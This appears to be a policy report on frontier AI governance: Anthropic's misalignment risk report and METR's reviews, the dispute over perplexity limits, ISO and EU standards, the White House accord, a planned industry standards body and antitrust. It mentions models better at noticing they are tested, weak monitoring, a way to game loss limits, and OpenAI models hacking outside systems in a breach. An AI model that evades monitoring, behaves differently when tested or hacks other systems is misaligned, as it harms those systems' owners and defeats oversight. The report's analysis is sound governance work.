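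### What outside reviewers could establish about Anthropic

Because no single test is good enough, some developers now make a written argument from many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August report does this for misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe undetected misalignment, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It also lists ways this could be wrong, including that the models' hidden abilities may be stronger than it believes. It rates the risk of catastrophe as low, up from very low in its previous report.

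METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. But they called the report's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

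The reason a model is judged safe matters more than the rating. If it is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, the judgment no longer holds as models improve. A rule that recorded only the rating, "low", would leave out that reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The public is relying on a review that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact, although Anthropic did neither and METR changed none of its conclusions.

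In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much more access, on whether Anthropic's models were speeding up AI research. METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded. METR and Anthropic differed about the threshold even though they had seen much of the same private evidence. The UK government had wanted thresholds on which such observers would agree.

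Nobody else can easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry in a race, but the redactions leave outsiders to take the judgement on trust. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

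### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that would depend less on choosing the right tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The tester runs the model on text it has not seen in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with recorded probabilities p₁ to p_N:

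log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would do better, with a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

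The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, close to the second model in the example above.

Pachocki favors perplexity as a measure because it has outlasted the others. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, while loss, from which perplexity is calculated, kept falling. New abilities appeared as loss fell, and nobody knew in advance which ones would. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and the results became groundbreaking when it moved to the model at 0.76. A test for a known danger cannot detect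 an ability that nobody has thought to test for, but a limit on perplexity might at least mark when to expect one. Pachocki wants a limit soon because he thinks AI could produce a burst of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

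The first is that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. These are the figures for four OpenAI models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home:

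| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. He sees reinforcement learning as mostly drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. If so, a limit on pretraining also indirectly limits what later training can achieve. OpenAI's own loss curve fits this argument poorly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so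 nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from other sources. A limit on pretraining would therefore have done little to restrain progress over that period. Since GPT-5.3, however, pretraining has improved quickly again, so loss may track progress better over the next few years than it did over the last few.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily cheat by training a model so that its loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, and 1% of the tokens in the test text contain a Z. If its developer trains it to give each of those tokens a probability of one in ten million, its log-perplexity rises to 0.85. The model now appears to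 comply comfortably with a limit of 0.76, though it is almost as useful as before. An inspector who knew to look for this trick would spot it, but there are subtler ones.

Honest developers would also struggle to compare their numbers. Perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two equally good models assign the same total probability to a text, and the logarithm of that probability is −800, a company that divides the text into 1,000 tokens reports 0.80, while one that divides it into 900 reports 0.89. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Averaging over characters would remove this problem, but the companies would still need a common text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own internal code, which its rivals presumably cannot use to test their models.

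The third drawback is that companies unable to improve pretraining under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones helped cause some recent incidents. In its automated tests, its models with larger pretraining also had lower (better) misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this comparison with caution because newer models are also better at noticing that they are being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another concern from Anthropic's reply, that developers could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train, so progress would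 jump when the limit rose.

A limit on perplexity has these faults, but the alternative already in law may be worse. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, and many took far fewer, so most of them would not count as frontier models by that measure. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers keep learning to do more with less of it. A limit on perplexity would at least reflect improvements in pretraining that come from better methods. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a simple limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They also think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

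Kaplan would use several measures together:

- the model's general ability after all its training
- direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

The first brings back the saturated benchmarks that Pachocki wanted to escape, and on the last, METR and Anthropic could not agree whether a threshold had been crossed. Kaplan also supports auditors who work inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to help build the next one. The delay would be easier to check than the other measures, because an inspector with access to the company's records could compare the dates.

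Nobody has yet proposed the number at which developers would stop. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. His example of a milestone that would let developers go further is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes as it works. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify how anyone would measure that milestone or who would verify it.

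## Formal standards bodies and the European route

Industries that cannot agree on how to measure something usually take the problem to a standards body. For AI, the main ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in Geneva that run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards organisations, one per country. In Europe, two similar bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards that can acquire legal force.

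### How a committee makes a standard

At ISO and IEC a standard goes through five stages:

1. A member proposes a topic. The others vote for 12 weeks, and the project goes ahead if two-thirds of the votes are in favour and at least four or five countries offer experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes drafts, and the committee comments on them until it reaches consensus. Consensus does not mean unanimity, only that no important group keeps up its opposition on a major point. This stage usually takes longest.
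3. All the national members vote and comment on the draft, again for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. Members hold a final vote lasting eight weeks, which they can skip if the draft needs no more technical changes.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies, which pays for part of their work.

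Developing a standard usually takes about three years. Committees then typically revise it every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, although they can start sooner.

CEN and CENELEC, which Euronews (2025) describes as made up of 34 national bodies, work in much the same way, holding a public enquiry on the draft and then a formal vote. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also ask them for a "harmonised standard" to support a particular law. The Commission checks the finished text and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it complies with the matching part of the law. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, with lawmakers writing the essential requirements and the committees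 supplying the technical detail.

### Who sits on the committees

The experts' employers generally pay for their time. To join the European committee on AI, known as JTC 21, a company pays a membership fee to a national standards body and asks for a place in its delegation. A company with branches in several countries can do this several times. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert who saw people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, then realised that they all had the same line manager.

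The Observatory searched online and found 143 people who claimed to take part in JTC 21. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for companies or consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. But in a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Neither count is conclusive, because the Observatory could find only people who advertise their involvement, and an "independent" expert may have industry clients. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers, and the Commission said it did not know them.

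The number of participants matters less than the material they bring. Drafting often starts with no text and an open call for contributions, so a company can offer its existing internal policy as the first draft. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to address the secrecy of the process.

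The Commission defends the companies' role, reasonably, because they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. It also funds four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, which together receive about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind. AI safety researchers have no similar funded representation, so they would have to find the fees and the time themselves, for work that rarely counts as a publication and that confidentiality rules prevent them from discussing freely. ISO and IEC also take up topics that their members propose in response to market demand, and it is not obvious which companies would push for work on the danger of a model escaping its developer's control.

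Poorer countries have a formal advantage at ISO and IEC, where every national delegation has an equal vote. Their joint AI committee includes Egypt, Brazil and India. But a vote on a finished draft gives a country much less influence than a seat in the group that wrote it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, notes that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to take part, while Big Tech staff attend for up to 80 hours a week, presumably split between several people.

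### Why a certificate does not show that a model is safe

ISO and IEC have published AI standards on vocabulary, risk management, bias and the robustness of neural networks. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023 and sets out a system for managing AI. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects on the public, audits itself, and corrects what it finds. An outside firm can certify that the company does these things.

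None of this requires a particular limit on what a model can do. Two developers may have identical models that can break into a hospital's network. If one decides not to release such a model and the other decides that monitoring its users is enough, both can earn the certificate, provided they follow their own procedures and keep the records. By contrast, the European safety standard for toys sets a specific limit: a toy for children under three may not contain a part that fits entirely inside a small cylinder of fixed dimensions. Anyone with the cylinder can check a toy and get the same answer. A similar standard for frontier models would need an equally repeatable test, which does not exist yet.

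The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not be used even for the AI Act's rules on quality management. The two texts define risk differently. ISO generally defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, in practice the organisation's own, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A release that injures people outside the organisation might be a small risk under ISO's definition and a large one under the Act's.

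Few companies use formal AI standards, according to the 50 experts on AI standards whom Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a case study of fairness in language models. The interviewees said that some companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. One reason for the low adoption is that industry groups and AI safety institutes publish guidance on similar topics. Buyers do not force wider adoption either. A dominant retailer can require its suppliers to hold a certificate, but AI models go to customers in every sector, and few of them have that much power over a developer.

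### The European Union's standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was meant to solve the adoption problem by attaching legal benefits to standards. Most of its detailed rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act requires these systems to be accurate and to have proper risk management, good data and human oversight, and relies on standards to define what "proper" and "good" mean in practice.

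| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for the standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission renews its request, with a deadline of August 2025, which they also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | An amending law takes effect and postpones the rules on high-risk systems |
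| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first harmonised standard |

The first standard, on quality management, took almost three and a half years from the original request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that the Commission has since listed it in the Official Journal. A company that follows it gets the presumption of conformity for that one duty. Most of the other standards were still in development in October.

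Part of the delay comes from the size of the committee and the need for consensus. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art, and that Europe has been slow with much simpler products. The revision of its cement standard has been under way for over a decade.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the shortened procedure, in which a small group of experts already on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, members would skip the formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. It would also hurt critics and small organisations that could not get into the drafting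 group, because they depend on the later stages to change the text.

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers cited the late standards as a reason for the delay but did not tie the new dates to when the standards are published. This was sensible, because companies on the committee could have gained more time by drafting slowly if the dates had depended on the standards.

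### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Almost nothing in those standards bears on frontier models, which the Act treats separately as "general-purpose" models. The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The harms that concern the Commission include chemical and biological incidents,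 loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

A code of practice supplies the detail instead. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission in about ten months, taking comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. They agree to:

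- write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office
- set measurable risk tiers, based on what the model can do, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before release
- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds nobody qualified
- send the AI Office a report on the model
- protect unreleased weights against theft
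- report serious incidents within fixed times, such as two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than any other current text to answering all five questions a shared protocol has to settle. It specifies the risks to measure, the actions to take and the authority that checks compliance, and the AI Act provides for fines. But each company sets its own risk tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, so two signatories can still set different limits.

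The code's first signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. Refusing to sign does not remove a developer's legal duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the AI Office expects a developer either to sign or to comply in another way. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity, so a company that follows all of it may still have to show that it complies with the Act.

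The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month (Mätzler gives the 24th and Mondaq the 29th). One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks on compliance. The other went to companies the Commission did not name, including developers of some of the world's most advanced models, and asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. A developer that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

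etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments, and that in extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. It had not publicly used these powers by early December, so it is too early to judge whether enforcement works. But the requests show that an authority can make several frontier developers answer the same questions at the same time, which was not possible under the voluntary commitments.

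### Whether European rules spread

Supporters of the Act hope it will bind companies well beyond Europe through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". The European market is too large to abandon, so companies adapt their products to its rules. If making one version for the whole world is cheaper than making two, people elsewhere get the European version, and their governments may later copy the law. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say the EU's data protection law had a similar effect, forcing organisations around the world to change how they handle personal data.

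The argument is strongest for the parts of AI development that a company cannot divide by region. A developer trains a model once, so if it tests the model for biological risks or secures the weights in order to sell in Europe, people elsewhere benefit too. Release is much easier to divide by region. Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold models that handle images from the EU, citing European regulators, and released them elsewhere. A developer can also train a model and use it internally for months before selling it anywhere.

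Other governments have shown little sign of copying the EU's rules. The London think tank Chatham House finds that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialise in AI". Countries that might have followed the EU have turned away from strict regulation and towards other regional bodies or deals with the United States and China. Critics also accuse European policymakers of over-regulating an industry in which Europe has few leading companies. The EU itself has become less strict and has postponed some of its rules.

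Many European AI standards derive from ISO/IEC work, so countries that shape ISO/IEC standards can also influence Europe's. In November 2026, Chinese officials announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI, developed under Chinese leadership, according to *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. They also plan to adapt another 78 Chinese national standards for international use. The announcement may overstate the legal effect, since a European body can adopt an international standard without the Commission listing it. American and Chinese experts still sit on the same ISO/IEC committee despite their countries' rivalry.

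The Act therefore probably affects what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with models they sell in Europe. It has not given them the same obligations as their Chinese competitors, and it has not prompted the governments of the two leading countries to adopt anything similar.

### Whether formal standards are too slow

The dates above are good evidence that formal standards bodies move too slowly for AI. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for making a European standard from six years to four. Less than four years passed between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and December 2026, and in that time AI models went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to proving famous conjectures. A committee that had started writing a test of dangerous abilities in 2023 would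 have published it after models were already scoring near the maximum.

Cutting out votes can save only months, because most of the time goes into agreeing on a text. Another option is to change who drafts the standards. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a "twin track", in which the existing bodies would keep writing ordinary product standards while the Commission presided over the drafting of others. This would reduce industry's influence, and it could also be faster, judging by the ten months that the code of practice took. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that might write safety standards. A small group of like-minded states would respond quickly but have little legitimacy, a global body like the ISO/IEC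 committee would be legitimate but slow, and a group that included China would fall somewhere between the two. The paper suggests that the like-minded group set safety thresholds and that the group including China work on incident response plans.

Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal bodies should standardise what is already well established, which they call the "trailing edge", and form partnerships with newer, more agile institutions that write the detailed technical specifications. For frontier models, a standard could specify when in development a company must test, how many attempts the model gets, which records the company must keep and how much access an outside evaluator receives. The standard would refer to whichever test an AI safety institute had most recently approved, and the institute could replace a test as soon as models had mastered it. Regulators already do something similar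 with flu vaccines, where manufacturers keep an approved process and change the virus strains each year.

This answers the complaint about speed fairly well, but the institute would still have to choose the level at which a developer must stop. The formal body would have handed over that decision without making it any easier. The EU would also face a legal problem, because its Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must check the final drafts. A test that changed every few months would either escape this check or have to wait for it. The Commission's checklist also calls for reproducible tests, and many tests of frontier models are not reproducible.

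Wasi and colleagues propose something less ambitious, a common format for reporting risks. Each AI system would carry a file that software can read, with a version number and standard fields. A regulator could automatically compare it with another system's file or with its own country's legal limits. Countries would have to agree on the format but not on the limits. The model is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which spread in the United States without a treaty because the government required it from its suppliers.

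Their fields cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so the proposal would need extending to address catastrophic risk. A version for frontier models might record which dangerous abilities the developer tested, how many attempts it allowed, whether the safeguards were on, and which incidents had happened since the last version. A regulator in Singapore could then see that one developer's higher score on hacking exercises came from allowing more attempts, and that its model might be no more capable than a rival's. The regulator would still need an inspector to check whether either developer had run the tests as described.

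## Rules written by the companies themselves

Frontier developers can write safety rules without waiting for a standards committee. They know the technology, and so few companies build frontier models that the leading ones can all meet together. They formed an industry body in 2023 and signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. Three of them are now planning an organisation that would look more like a regulator.

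### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders wanted it to advance safety research, identify best practices, and help companies and policymakers share information, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI Launch Forum To Promote Safe, Responsible AI Development*. The forum has since published papers on evaluations and safety frameworks, and its members made the 2025 information-sharing agreement.

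The Forum has announced no penalty for a member that ignores its recommendations or keeps a vulnerability to itself. The lack of a penalty matters less for sharing warnings, because a developer that tells its rivals about a new way to trick models loses little and may get a useful warning in return. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese groups from copying their models, which also protects their revenue. Testing a model for three more months before release brings a company no such benefit, and the Forum's members have not agreed to anything of that kind.

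### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, are not among the signatories. The accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company must set up:

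1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended."
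4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord clearly responds to the July breach of Hugging Face and similar accidents. Its fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from the checking team and the auditor, may be the most useful because it lets safety warnings reach the board without going through executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

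The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor checks the controls against the company's own intentions. Before the July breach, an auditor applying the accord's wording could have reported that OpenAI's sandbox was weak. But OpenAI had switched off the hacking filters intentionally, so the auditor would have had no clear basis for objecting.

The companies also left several matters open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly and write standards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, sees it as a strength that developers can choose their own auditors, because they do not have to wait for the government to license one. But an auditor whose client can replace it next year has a reason to be lenient. This summer, OpenAI's outside investigators agreed to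 a narrow scope, and nothing in the accord would prevent that from happening again. The auditor's findings go to the board committee and do not have to be published, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that does nothing.

The signatories disagree about how much they have settled. The text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu interprets Sacks's statement as a claim that the work is finished.

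### Whether a regulator could enforce a voluntary promise

American law does punish some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if the company misleads reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. Suppose a developer signs the accord, advertises that an independent auditor checks its safeguards, and never hires one. It has deceived any hospital that chose its model partly because of that claim, and the FTC can sue without any new law on AI. The Cato Institute argues that by making the commitment public, the government has found a way to enforce what is in theory self-regulation.

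The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers. Ruberry (2026) reported the investigation in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* the day after the accord, although the FTC had begun it in the summer. In October the agency sent both companies subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and demands marketing materials and records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told the public with what it did. The FTC has used the same powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, so a case about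 careless AI testing would be a modest extension.

Consumer law has serious gaps as a way to enforce the accord, though. It is easy to check whether a company hired an auditor as promised, but not whether its controls are "robust", and the Cato Institute asks who would decide. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, which may last 20 years, and can fine the company for breaking it. In the earlier example of two developers, a developer gained 15 more by cutting tests than by testing fully, and an order to behave better next time probably wouldn't cancel out that gain.

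Consumer law is also poorly suited to helping the victims of frontier AI accidents. Hugging Face did not rely on anything OpenAI had advertised about its tests. The FTC could instead call the testing unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested a simpler rule, under which developers who instruct agents in hacking tests would be liable for any resulting hacks.

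Enforcing promises gives developers a reason to sign fewer of them and word them vaguely, because a company cannot break a promise it never made. Developers can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February with its promise to pause, because changing a policy in public is not in itself deceptive. The Cato Institute, by contrast, worries about the government having too much power. Companies do not know whether a good audit protects them from a lawsuit, or whether officials might use other tools, such as the export controls Cato says Anthropic faced over its Mythos and Fable models.

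### The planned Standards Authority

Some of the same companies want an organisation that would do more than the accord. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Thomas (2026), who proposed such a body for AI in April, describes how quickly the idea spread. Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a federally supervised standards body in July and told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year.

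Hassabis wanted the new body to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He thought most of the money would have to come from industry, because the testers would need a lot of computing power and salaries high enough to attract very good engineers. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on the idea.

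A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by the technology site The Information and does not say who objected. The industry was divided too. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the plan, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

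Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch their organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No report of its opening had appeared by early December. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

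If the Standards Authority opens, it could fill two of the gaps in the accord. Companies could still choose their auditors, but only from a list of qualified ones, and the auditors would have common tests to apply. It might also settle some disagreements about measurement, since three of the leading developers would have to agree on how many attempts a model gets and who grades the answers.

The Standards Authority's powers and membership are much less clear. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that fails a test or hides an incident. A stockbroker who leaves FINRA generally cannot go on selling to the public, because federal law requires membership, but a developer could leave the Standards Authority and keep operating as before. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if insurers, large customers or government buyers insisted on membership, and there is no sign yet that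 they will.

The plan did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Without Meta and xAI, the members would bear the cost of extra testing while close rivals did not. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that any workable regulation has to address this collective action problem, and that financial regulators have spent nearly a century refining industry bodies under federal supervision. The three companies have kept the industry body, but at least for now it would no longer be under federal supervision.

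### What competitors may lawfully agree on

Antitrust law limits what any of these bodies can do. It aims to stop competitors from acting together at their customers' expense, and the main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those in which rivals fix prices or limit how much they sell. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

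Suppose OpenAI discovers a phrase that makes models ignore their safeguards, and tells Google and Anthropic. Each company fixes its own model, and they go on competing over price, quality and release dates. Customers get safer products and lose nothing. Now suppose the three companies agree not to release a stronger model before next July. Even if they sincerely fear what it could do, customers wait longer for better products, while the companies, much like a cartel, go on selling their old models without worrying that a rival will overtake them.

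Most proposals fall between these two cases. A legal analysis on Mondaq draws roughly the following distinctions, though the outcome always depends on the details.

| What rivals might do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks, misuse and vulnerabilities | Low |
| Share reports of accidents and ways of preventing them | Low |
| Test models together or write common tests | Modest, if companies decide independently what to do with the results |
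| Discuss planned release dates, training budgets or unreleased capabilities | Considerable |
| Agree to delay releases or slow development | High |

The main precedent for the low-risk cases concerns cybersecurity. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice, which share responsibility for antitrust, published a statement saying that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by exchanging technical details about hacking, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it. The statement did not cover the exchange of prices, output or business plans. In 2015 Congress went further and passed a narrow exemption for sharing cyber threat information, while making clear that it did not permit price-fixing.

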